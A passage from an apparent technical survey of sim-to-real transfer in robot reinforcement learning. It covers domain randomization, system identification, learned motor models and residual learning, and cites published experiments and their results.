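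A larger set of models protects only against the kinds of error it describes. It also lowers the guaranteed return and can lead the designer to policies too cautious to be worth running. Lehtomaki and colleagues observed that every model is reasonable only for a certain range of inputs, that people rarely state this range, and that "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory". Measurements can show that a plant lies outside the set, for example by recording a transition that every model in the set rules out. Measurements that agree with the set support it only for the conditions tested.

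## Robot experiments: training across many simulated variations

Engineers can respond to an inaccurate simulator by improving it or by training a policy that tolerates its errors. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* calls these approaches shrinking the gap and hardening the policy. Domain randomization takes the second approach, and researchers have tested it mostly on laboratory robots.

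### A new simulator for every episode

The designer lists the simulator parameters that might be wrong, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and gives each one a range. At the start of every episode, the program draws a value for each parameter and sets up a simulator with those values. The policy runs in it for one episode and earns a return. The learning program then adjusts the policy to raise its average return over all draws,

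$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ stands for the drawn parameters and $p$ for the distribution that the designer chose.

A policy gains little from exploiting a simulator parameter's wrong value if that value changes every episode. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces this idea to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 that designers completely randomize every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomize every aspect that has one.

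### Random images

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used only visual randomization, which changes what a simulated camera records, and not dynamics randomization, which changes how things move. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. The training images had random lighting, camera positions and clutter, and deliberately unrealistic textures such as checkerboards in random colours. On 480 real images of eight geometric objects, the typical error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot arm running standard motion-planning software used the network's estimates to pick the right object out of clutter in 38 of 40 attempts.

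The variety of the images mattered more than their realism. Accuracy fell sharply when the training set had fewer than 1,000 textures. When the training images had no clutter, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. However, the network only estimated positions, and conventional software moved the arm.

A later experiment at OpenAI shows that accuracy in simulation can be a poor guide to accuracy on real images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate a cube's orientation from three cameras, with and without randomized images. In simulation, the network trained without randomization had an error of 4 degrees, compared with 6.5 degrees for the one trained with it. On real images, its error was 129 degrees, compared with 8 degrees.

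### Random physics

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to push a puck across a table with a seven-jointed arm. An attempt succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of its target. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times the default) and joint damping (from a fifth to twenty times the default). They did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved visibly differently under the same commands.

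| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the arm | Attempts on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last 8 states and commands as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, network with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The simulated scores come from simulators with random parameters, which explains why the policy trained without randomization did badly in simulation too. The increase from 0% to 89% combines the effects of randomization and memory. Among the policies without memory, randomization raised success on the arm from 0 of 10 attempts to 8 of 12, a large effect even with so few attempts.

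Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy with memory while keeping one property fixed at a time. Success on the arm fell to 29% without random timing between commands and to 25% without sensor noise, but only to 64% with the masses of the arm's parts fixed. The timing result fits the earlier example in which two small lags destabilized a control loop. The differences between properties may also explain why the method works so much better than the theoretical bounds suggest. With 95 parameters, training almost never draws a simulator close to the real arm in every respect, but many of the parameters may hardly affect the task.

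OpenAI then moved to a robot that was harder to control, a five-fingered hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on a target or reached 50 targets. The policy trained with all randomizations reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 on the real hand, compared with a median of 0 on the real hand for the policy trained without any.

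Two policies trained with only part of the randomization both had a median of 2. One was trained without the random physics. The other was trained without effects that Andrychowicz and colleagues had added because the simulator didn't model them, such as delays, play in the motors, tracking markers that briefly disappear and small random pushes on the block. The researchers interleaved the trials of the different policies so that wear on the hand would affect all of them alike. But each policy had only ten trials, and the best one's results ranged from 1 to 50.

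Randomization also made training much slower. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to master the block in a single simulator, and about 100 years to do equally well in the randomized ones. This took 1.5 hours of computing time without randomization and 50 hours with it.

### Identifying the plant while controlling it

A policy without memory must use one compromise for every friction coefficient in the range, while one with memory can adapt as it runs, as with the miswired valve. Most of these experiments used an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. On OpenAI's hand, a policy without memory reached a median of 3.5 targets, compared with 13 for one with memory, though the two sets of trials were run at different times.

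There is direct evidence that the policy's internal state holds information about the system being controlled. After five seconds of simulated handling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could use this state to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although they had not trained the network to record size. Akkaya and colleagues erased their policy's memory in the middle of simulated trials with a Rubik's cube. The next turn of the cube took longer, and then the policy sped up again. When they disabled a random joint of the simulated hand, failures rose sharply and then became rarer as the policy adjusted, but it never did as well as with an intact hand.

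Such a policy has to act before it has learned much about the plant. In the simulated trials, failures were most likely during the first few turns, and the real hand also seemed more likely to drop the cube early. On a hazardous plant, the policy would issue its least informed commands right after being switched on.

Learning to identify and control a plant at the same time is difficult, so designers use information that only a simulator can provide. Peng and colleagues gave the true parameter values to the critic, a second network that predicts future return during training and is not used afterwards. In *teacher-student training*, the designer first trains a teacher policy whose inputs include the exact state of the simulation and often the drawn parameters. A student policy, the only one that runs on the real robot, then learns to reproduce the teacher's commands from noisy sensor readings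 and their history, which are all the robot will have. In many versions, the student's commands drive the simulation at this stage, so the student also learns what the teacher would do after a student's mistake.

Recent humanoid work uses this teacher-student scheme. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) trains expert policies on noiseless states and then a student that receives noisy inputs and depth images. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which fits humanoids with extra limbs, also trains a teacher and a student. However, imitating the teacher cannot give the student information that its own inputs lack. A teacher that receives the floor's friction as input can shorten its first step on ice, but a student may have to slip before its input history contains any sign of the ice.

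Another option is to estimate the parameters explicitly. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a network that turns recent transitions into a short list of numbers, the *context*, which the policy receives along with the state. The task was to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. They trained three policies per method and tested each policy 60 times on a real arm, with three surfaces and four boxes. Ordinary domain randomization succeeded in 69% of attempts, and adding a context network trained to help predict the next state raised this to 78%. With unevenly loaded boxes, the same change raised success from 32% to 48%.

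Other ways of training the context network worked less reliably. With uneven loads, a network trained to output the true parameters scored 33%, which was no real improvement. A network trained on the policy's own objective averaged 31%, partly because one of its three training runs had failed even in simulation. The baseline policy had no memory, so the experiment doesn't test whether an explicit context works better than an LSTM, a comparison Iannotta and colleagues leave to future work.

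With the evenly loaded boxes, the best method's success rate fell from 99% in simulation to 78% on the real arm. The boxes weighed 283 to 824 grams, well inside the training range of 100 grams to 1 kilogram. The real friction coefficients were hard to measure, so some may have been outside their training ranges. The simulator may also have had errors that no parameter described.

### How wide to make the ranges

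The designer has to choose how widely to vary each parameter. Narrow ranges may leave out the real plant, while wide ones slow down training and force the policy to compromise. Iannotta and colleagues measured how much this compromise lowered returns on a simulated pendulum, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better. When only gravity varied, a policy without context scored −355, and one that received the true value scored −280. When gravity, length and mass all varied, the scores were −575 and −384. The compromise therefore lowered returns by 75 points with one unknown and 191 with three. With three unknowns, the best context network scored −382 in simulation, recovering all of the loss. On hardware, they cite earlier work on deformable objects in which randomizing the camera position helped transfer but too much randomization could prevent it.

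Akkaya and colleagues responded to this dilemma with *automatic domain randomization*, which widens the ranges during training. It starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. The program periodically picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does. After enough of these tests, it moves that end of the range outwards by a fixed step if the average score is above an upper threshold, or inwards if it is below a lower one. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Gravity in a real laboratory doesn't vary this much, but Akkaya and colleagues reason that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every simulator, so it has to learn to adapt.

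They tested the method on the 2018 block task. The table gives the average number of targets reached, out of 50, in 500 simulated trials and in 10 real ones.

| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first reported | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| The same policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges of 2018 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
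| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The new policy with hand-chosen ranges and the policy with automatic ranges and the same training time differ only in their ranges. They score almost the same in simulation, but on the physical hand the automatic one reaches five times as many targets. Someone choosing by simulated score would have picked the worse policy. The comparison somewhat favors the automatic method, because the hand had changed since 2018 and nobody had retuned the old ranges. The best policy also had far more training and computing power than the others, so its score cannot be attributed to wider ranges alone.

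The Rubik's cube was a harder test of the same approach. Conventional software chose which faces to turn, and the policy carried out the turns. In each of ten trials, Akkaya and colleagues placed a solved cube in the hand and had the policy perform the same random scramble, which is about as hard as solving a scrambled cube. The best policy completed half the scramble in 60% of trials and the full scramble, 43 moves, in 20%, using a cube with built-in sensors for the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and 0%. A policy trained with hand-chosen randomization ranges did not complete half the scramble in any trial.

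Automatic randomization widens the ranges of simulator parameters as long as the policy performs well in simulation, without measuring the physical system. The final ranges show what the policy can handle in simulation, but the physical system may still fall outside them.

Another response is to measure the robot first and then use ranges that fit the data. Peng and colleagues varied the gains of the motor controllers from half to double their default values. *ASAP* (2025), a method for agile humanoid motion, varies them only between 0.925 and 1.05 times the default. *PHUMA* (2025) lists a range of 10% either way for BeyondMimic, a scheme for training humanoids to imitate human motion. Friction ranges remain wide, at 0.2 to 1.1 in *ASAP* and 0.3 to 1.6 in *PHUMA*. That seems sensible, since an engineer can measure a robot's motors in advance but not every floor it will walk on.

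Some designers increase the variation during training. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* keeps the physical ranges narrow while the experts and the student learn, then widens them in the last phase. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids on recorded human movement, starts on flat ground so that the teacher can learn the movement's style before rough terrain disturbs it.

Randomized dynamics are not always necessary. Xie, Da and colleagues, in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, transferred walking policies to the four-legged robot Laikago without randomized dynamics or any adaptation on the robot, although earlier work on the same robot had suggested that randomization was needed. Such conflicts are hard to resolve when laboratories use different robots and change several things at once. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, therefore compared the usual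 techniques on a single humanoid while controlling the other variables. They tested randomized dynamics, a history of past states, modelled noise and delay, the choice of state inputs, random pushes and network size. Most other reports describe a complete system that worked, so they show little about how much the randomization contributed.

### Physics that no range covers

Randomizing a parameter varies the strength of an effect the simulator already contains. Suppose a real joint sticks until the motor's torque exceeds 1 newton-metre, but the simulator's only friction is damping, a resistance proportional to speed. A torque of 0.5 newton-metres then moves the simulated joint, quickly or slowly, at every damping value, while the real joint stays still. Training a policy across any range of damping values therefore never includes a joint that stays still under a small torque.

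*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a legged robot that could only walk backward after training with the usual randomization, and fell when it tried to walk forward. The researchers recorded the backward walking, fitted a neural network model of the motors to the recordings and trained again with that model. The robot then walked stably on flat ground but failed on stairs, possibly because the recordings contained only backward walking on flat ground. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) also reports serious trouble transferring to a four-legged robot, despite randomized friction, mass and terrain, until training included a learned motor model.

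Designers can also randomize an effect missing from the simulator, but they first have to notice that it matters and add a term for it. *HuMBLE* added random joint friction for the humanoid Atlas because the linkage in its ankles tends to stick.

Random forces are a cruder substitute that doesn't require anyone to know what the simulator is missing. *HiLo* (2025) replaces a long list of hand-tuned ranges with random joint torques of up to 10% of each motor's limit, plus a random delay. Such forces can make a policy less dependent on precise motion, but they are unrelated to what the robot is doing, whereas sticking always opposes the start of a movement. Andrychowicz and colleagues applied random pushes in simulation, but the real block still sometimes caught its edge in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. With a sphere, the real hand managed only a few rotations in a row,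 perhaps because the team had not randomized anything related to rolling.

Sometimes the better solution is to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator gets wrong. A humanoid's knee motors act as brakes during deep crouches and feed power back into the electronics. A policy can exploit how a simulator caps torque, and the same motion can trip the overcurrent protection on the real robot. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* therefore subtracts reward when braking power exceeds 150 watts, though this protects the robot only against a failure that its designers already understood.

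### Learning from failures on the robot

Most of these policies transferred zero-shot, but their designers had often learned from earlier failures on the same robot. Akkaya and colleagues write that the 2018 success took a lot of manual tuning and repeated checks on the real hand. The walking policies in *HuMBLE* looked fine in simulation, but on hardware the robots often stumbled because their ankles were too stiff when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The researchers then added random terrain roughness to the training. The last step in Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe for transfer is to adjust the simulator after real trials and train again. This works well if a fall means an afternoon of repairs, but the operator of a tokamak or a chemical plant cannot let one controller after another fail to find out what physics the simulator is missing.

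Ten trials are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Completing two full scrambles in ten trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. The rate also depends heavily on the length of the task. If every move had the same independent chance of success, a 20% chance of completing 43 moves would correspond to 96% per move, and a controller running continuously at that level would fail within minutes.

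Even a well-measured success rate can go out of date. The 2018 policy fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again, presumably because the hardware and the simulation had changed. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that broken hardware was one of their main difficulties and that repairs often changed the hand's behaviour.

Failures in these tasks had mild consequences, usually a puck in the wrong place or a block on the floor, and the scores counted successes without recording how bad each failure was. In a hazardous plant, a policy that fails rarely but violently could be worse than one that fails more often but stops safely.

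## Robot experiments: fitting the simulator to measured data

Engineers can reduce the simulator's errors through *system identification* instead of training a policy to tolerate them. They record how the physical system responds to known commands, then adjust the simulator until it responds in nearly the same way.

### From recordings to parameters

An engineer first *excites* the plant, which means sending it commands that make it respond in informative ways, and records the commands and the sensor readings $y_t$. A program then replays the commands in the simulator for many candidate values of the parameters $\theta$, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. It keeps the values that predict the readings best:

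$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_t \big\|y_t^{\text{real}} - y_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\big\|^2 + \|\theta-\theta_0\|_W^2$$

The second term penalizes values far from the engineer's initial estimates $\theta_0$. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* includes this term in its version for two-legged robots. Finally, the engineer tests the fitted simulator on recordings that the program did not use.

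A small prediction error does not prove that the parameters are right, because different parameters can produce the same recording. Consider a room with thermal resistance $R$ and heat capacity $C$. If $x$ is how much warmer the room is than the outdoors and $P$ is the heating power, then

$$C\,\frac{dx}{dt} = P - \frac{x}{R}.$$

Overnight, with the heating off, the indoor-outdoor temperature difference $x$ decays as $e^{-t/(RC)}$, which depends only on the product $RC$. A room with a resistance of 2 K/kW and a capacity of 5 kWh/K and a room with 4 K/kW and 2.5 kWh/K both have a time constant of 10 hours, so they cool identically and we cannot distinguish them from overnight data, however much we collect. But under 1 kW of steady heating, the first room settles 2 K above the outdoor temperature and the second 4 K. A policy trained on the wrong room would therefore be trained with half or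 twice the real steady-state warming.

With the penalty term, the program returns a single answer even from overnight data, but those data determine only the product $RC$. The initial estimates determine how it splits into $R$ and $C$. A short burst of heating does not help much. After an hour at 1 kW, starting from the outdoor temperature, the rooms have warmed by 0.19 K and 0.38 K, a difference that a coarse thermometer could miss. The recordings have to include the kinds of command that the policy will use and run long enough to show their effects.

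### Commands that reveal the parameters

Measured robot motion can also fit more than one set of parameters. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, found that a light, long pole and a heavy, short one can both fit the motion of a pole balanced on a cart. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, point out that doubling a joint's inertia, damping and controller gains together leaves its motion unchanged, so they treat the gains as known and fit the other parameters. This equivalence is exact only when friction and torque limits have no effect.

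One method hangs a legged robot in the air and moves all its joints back and forth at a steadily rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. When a leg carries the robot, the body's inertia is 10 to 100 times that of the leg and motor, so recordings made on the ground would contain little information about the motor. Each joint has four unknowns (inertia, damping, friction and a position offset), and the whole robot has one delay, which makes 49 parameters for twelve joints. An evolutionary search tries 4,096 candidate sets at once and gradually concentrates on those that reproduce the recording.

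Ideally, the test frequencies extend to half the rate at which the policy issues commands, which is the highest frequency of motion the policy can excite. The structure of the four-legged robot ANYmal limited the tests to 2 Hz. Bjelonic and colleagues accept a maximum test frequency below the ideal if it is at least twice the highest frequency in the robot's gait, which was about 1 Hz for ANYmal.

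Training varied the pushes, ground friction and terrain but not the robots' own dynamics, and the resulting policies ran on three main robots and ten others. ANYmal used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than with earlier methods. Part of that saving presumably comes from the reward, which included a physical model of the motors' energy losses. The successful transfers suggest that parameters measured on unloaded legs were accurate enough for loaded ones, at least on these machines.

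Other recent methods design or search for informative motions. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) uses trained policies to collect the recordings. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) tested designed motions on the Booster K1 humanoid. The researchers assumed that matching left and right joints behave alike, which leaves fewer unknowns. They did not fit the body's mass distribution because they had only the robot's onboard sensors. All three identification methods they compared predicted new recordings better than the unfitted simulator did.

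Some mismatches come from software, and fitting physical parameters is the wrong way to correct them. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm whose simulator computed motion relative to each part's centre of mass by default, which the real controller did not necessarily do. The researchers first used the same controller in the simulator and on the real arm. They then fitted the simulated motors using Bjelonic and colleagues' method and reduced the typical joint error to under 2 degrees, but some mismatch remained.

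### Motors and delays

Many of the largest errors in simulated robots come from modeling the motors and the delays around them. The power supplies of a tokamak's magnets raise similar problems. In an early demonstration, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Sim-to-Real*, 2018) trained the small four-legged robot Minitaur to trot and gallop. They took a Minitaur apart, weighed and measured the pieces, and estimated each piece's inertia by assuming uniform density.

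The simulator's built-in motor model stayed stable at high gains that made real motors oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced it with the equations of an ideal electric motor, but when the learned policy ran on the real robot, the robot often sank to the ground or could not lift its feet. Torque in a real motor levels off as the current rises, so they added a measured torque-current curve to the model. They measured the delay by sending a motor a command lasting one time step and timing how long the movement took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the motor's own controller and typically 15 to 19 for the computer that ran the policy.

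The researchers then used the trot to compare the effects of improving the simulator and adding random pushes during training. For each of three training set-ups, they trained 100 policies, chose the three with the highest simulated returns and ran each one three times on the robot. All the chosen policies did well in simulation, but those from the original simulator performed poorly on the robot, whether or not training had included random pushes. Those trained in the improved simulator with pushes did about as well on the robot as in simulation. Leaving either the motor model or the delay out of the simulator made the policies fail.

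Peng and colleagues transferred a pushing policy with little calibration, which is consistent with this finding because their simulators varied the timing between commands. Random pushes on the body do not reproduce a delay that the simulator leaves out. Randomization also helped Minitaur once the simulator had improved. With randomization and only four sensor readings as input, all nine runs covered more than three metres without a fall. In simulated tests across many conditions, however, the randomized policies' returns were lower on average but varied less. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) concludes that designers of legged robots should improve the motor model first and randomize only the remaining uncertainty.

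### Learning the motor model from data

ANYmal's joints have springs between the motor and the leg, and an earlier physical model of them needed nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, instead trained a small neural network, the *actuator network*, to predict a joint's torque. Its inputs are the joint's position error and velocity now, 10 milliseconds ago and 20 milliseconds ago. A standard rigid-body simulator then computes the robot's motion from the torques.

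Recording took less than four minutes because twelve identical joints produced data at the same time. A simple controller moved the feet in waves of 1 to 25 Hz while people pushed the robot. When the recordings covered too few frequencies, the learned joints oscillated unnaturally in simulation.

On recordings held back from training, the network's typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed the motor responded instantly. When the trained walking policies controlled the robot, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74. The network's error was therefore about 30% higher under these policies than on the held-back recordings, though still far lower than the instant-response model's.

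On hardware, policies trained with simulated motors that responded instantly fell before completing a step, as did policies trained with a physical motor model that the researchers had tuned for more than a week. With the actuator network, the robot followed commanded speeds with an average error of 2.2%, compared with 1.1% in simulation. It also reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its previous record. Hwangbo and colleagues also trained these policies on 30 versions of the body with different masses and dimensions, which gave them some protection against errors in the body model.

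An actuator network of this kind needs torque measurements, which *ASAP* notes are unavailable on many widely used robots. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) instead fits a motor model to joint angles alone, using a simulator that computes how its predictions change with each parameter. Policies trained with the fitted model walked 46% farther than the baseline and turned off course 75% less.

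Neural networks are not always the best motor models. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) reports that, in five walking trials, its actuator model predicted torque better than three kinds of neural network, which had trouble with data unlike their training data. A simpler correction can also be enough. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports that the simulator's built-in motors moved like those of the robotic LEAP Hand only after the effective gains were fitted to recordings.

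Motor modelling may be harder for machinery in general than the published successes suggest. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use motors with low gear ratios, whose torque closely follows the current. The researchers add a controller to each real motor to make it respond like the simulated one, rather than fitting the simulator to the motor. They report zero-shot transfer on an arm, a wheeled robot with legs and a walking humanoid.

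### Fitting a distribution of simulators

A single best estimate doesn't show how uncertain the parameters still are. Ramos and colleagues compute a *posterior*, which is a probability distribution over parameters given the recordings. They run the simulator many times with random parameters and reduce each run to a few summary statistics. Then they train a network to output a distribution over parameters from those statistics, and apply it to the statistics of the real recording. For the room's overnight data, a good posterior would spread along all parameter pairs whose product is 10 hours, and the engineer could see from this that another experiment is needed.

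The posterior can also supply the ranges for domain randomization. Ramos and colleagues tested this on a robot arm moving an object with unknown friction, using a second simulation in place of real data. When the arm had one chance to slide the object to its target, training over the posterior worked much better than training over the whole plausible range. When the arm could keep pushing and use feedback to correct its mistakes, training over the whole range also worked well, so measuring the friction mattered less.

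If the simulator's equations omit an important effect, more recordings can narrow the posterior around parameter values that compensate for the missing effect in those recordings but give wrong predictions under other conditions.

SimOpt, the method in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018), trains a policy on a distribution of simulators, runs it three times on the robot, and shifts the distribution towards parameters that reproduce those runs. It limits the size of each shift, then trains again. In one task, the robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. The first policy missed, but after two rounds the robot succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. In the other task, it opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round.

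The recordings are made while the policy runs, so they cover the motions the task uses. But every round runs a policy trained in a simulator known to be wrong, which would be risky on a hazardous plant.

Chebotar and colleagues also compared SimOpt with wide randomization, in simulation only. Policies learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, but not 10 cm. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution of positions and shifted it, and after five rounds its policy could open the drawer with the cabinet 22 cm from its expected position.

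Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomization more systematically. In place of a real robot, they used a simulated pendulum with hidden mass and length. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Return on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
| Initial guess, no recordings | −771 |
| Whole plausible range, no recordings | −749 |
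| Estimate from 5 recordings | about −420 |
| Estimate from 10 recordings | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 recordings | −337 |

Training over the plausible range hardly helped, even though the range included the true values. Once recordings were available, randomizing around the estimate lowered the return, by 165 to 198 points for the widest range. With twice the sensor noise, reaching the plateau took closer to 50 recordings. The fitted mass and length still differed noticeably from the true values after 50 recordings, so the task evidently did not require exact values.

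The test favours measurement because both pendulums obey the same equations and only two numbers are unknown. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this and cite two studies whose results count against measurement when no parameter values could make the simulator match the real system. In one of them, training with random forces did about as well as a method that adapts while running. Many designers combine measurement with randomization. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), for example, fits the joints of an arm and hand to recordings and randomizes the objects they handle over wider ranges.

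### Learning what the equations leave out

Aljalbout and colleagues describe how designers handle effects that no choice of parameters can reproduce: they train a network on the differences between simulated and real motion and put it inside the simulator. Some of these networks correct the predicted state, as in a model of the air forces on a fast quadrotor. Others change the command before the simulator applies it.

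*ASAP* takes the second approach with the humanoid Unitree G1. Policies trained in simulation first imitate human motions on the real robot while cameras record the result. A second network, the *delta action model* $\pi^\Delta$, then learns to adjust the recorded commands so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

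If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for instance, the network learns to weaken the commands. The original policy then trains further in this corrected simulator, and the retrained policy runs on the robot without the network.

On the real robot, the average error in body position fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm (18%) for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm (30%) for a one-legged balancing pose that the delta action model was not trained on. The largest reduction that *ASAP* reports on the real robot is 52.7%. The hardware comparison covered two motions, and its only baseline was the policy without retraining.

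During data collection, the motions overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded clips, so the researchers settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints.

They also tested whether the method only made the policy more robust, as random noise would. In a transfer from one simulator to another, retraining with the learned corrections gave an error of 126 mm, while random noise gave at least 150 mm even at its best level. The learned corrections were largest at the knees and ankles and differed between left and right, a pattern that uniform noise cannot reproduce.

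### When a better fit does not help

*ASAP* also gives evidence that a closer fit can lead to a worse policy. The researchers trained policies in one simulator and used another, Genesis, in place of the real robot. The first column of results shows how far the corrected training simulator deviated from Genesis when it replayed one second of recorded commands. The second shows how far the retrained policies deviated from the target in the hardest motions.

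| Correction to the training simulator | Replay error | Policy's tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 mm | 175 mm |
| Fitted masses and gains | 76.5 mm | 186 mm |
| Learned correction to predicted states | 50.2 mm | 190 mm |
| Learned correction to commands | 36.9 mm | 129 mm |

The second and third rows have better replays than the first but worse policies, though these differences are small relative to the reported spread. When the target was a different simulator, however, fitted parameters raised the error from 148 to 165 mm, well beyond the spread. On easy motions in Genesis, the same kind of fit reduced the error from 140 to 127 mm.

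*ASAP* attributes the trouble with learned state corrections to overfitting. A replay tests the simulator only along recorded motions. As the policy retrains, it reaches states that no recording covers, where a flexible correction can be badly wrong, and the policy can learn to exploit those errors. The motor model fitted to a robot walking backward failed on stairs, perhaps for the same reason. Training the delta action model on 1.5-second stretches gave the most accurate replays, but 1-second stretches gave the best policies. Engineers therefore have to judge a fit by the policies it produces as well as by its prediction error.

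A good fit can also become inaccurate as the robot changes. *TAM* (2026) notes that learned motor models may need refitting when the hardware, the load or the condition of the motors moves outside the recorded data. Tan and colleagues randomized motor strength partly because motors wear. But such changes do not always cause failure. Hwangbo and colleagues used their policies unchanged through more than three months of heavy operation, during which the robot gained about 2 kg of equipment and a drive whose spring was three times stiffer.

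## Experiments on learned corrections and further training on hardware

Even a carefully fitted simulator has errors, and some appear only when a policy runs on the real equipment. Designers can continue training on that equipment, which avoids simulation errors, but bad attempts can damage it. To limit this risk, many keep a controller that already works and train only a correction to it, an approach called *residual learning*.

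### A correction added to a working controller

The command in residual learning is the base controller's output $b(s)$ plus the output of a neural network $f_\theta$, usually with a limit $c$ on the network's share:

$$u = b(s) + \mathrm{clip}\big(f_\theta(s),\,-c,\,c\big)$$

Clipping reduces any correction larger than $c$ to $c$. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes an earlier method, Policy Decorator, that bounds its corrections this way. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), Johannink, Bahl and colleagues trained corrections on a real robot without limiting their size.

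At each step, the program computes the network's correction, adds random noise to try out alternatives, adds the base controller's command and sends the sum to the robot. It records each step and uses the records to adjust the network towards a higher return, while the base controller stays fixed.

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) developed the same idea independently in *Residual Policy Learning*. They point out that any standard reinforcement learning program can learn the correction, because the base controller becomes part of the plant. If the plant's transition rule is $T(s' \mid s, u)$, the program learns under the rule $T(s' \mid s,\, b(s)+a)$, where $b(s)$ is the base controller's command and $a$ is the correction. They also set the last layer of the network to zero before training, so the first commands are exactly those of the base controller.

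In this scheme, if the base controller is a PID loop, its integral term gradually cancels a constant correction, as it would any other steady disturbance. A designer who wants a lasting change has to let the network adjust the setpoint instead.

### Early experiments

Johannink and colleagues had a robot arm lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-written controller moved the gripper, and the network had to learn a correction to handle the contacts. When the standing blocks were straight, the controller succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, with or without the correction. The researchers then started each standing block at random either straight or turned by 20 degrees. The controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. With the learned correction, which nudged the blocks into place, it succeeded in 15 of 20.

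Training took about 8,000 steps, or three hours on the real arm. The improvement is far too large to be chance, though with only 15 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 51% to 91%. Learning without the hand-written controller was slower and produced worse results. It also took the arm through a wider range of states, which Johannink and colleagues note can be dangerous on hardware.

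In a further experiment, they used a policy trained in simulation as the base controller and fixed the two standing blocks in place. Residual learning on the real arm then solved the task in under 1,000 steps, or roughly 20 minutes at the earlier rate. Most of the learning had happened in simulation, so training on hardware only had to correct for the simulator's errors.

Silver and colleagues tested six tasks, all in simulation. In four of them, they started from hand-written controllers with a known fault:

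| Task | Fault in the base controller | Success alone | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a slippery cube | Tuned for over five times the friction | 45% | about 100% |
| Pick up and place a cube | Gains too high, so the arm oscillates | 50% | about 100% |
| Pull a cube with a hook, noisy sensors | Designed for exact positions | 15% | about 80% |
| Pull odd objects with a hook over bumps | Designed for a cube on a flat table | 55% | just under 80% |

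Only friction had changed for the slippery cube, yet learning the correction took about a million simulated steps, more than 100 times as many as Johannink and colleagues used on their arm. Learning from scratch achieved nothing useful in either hook task.

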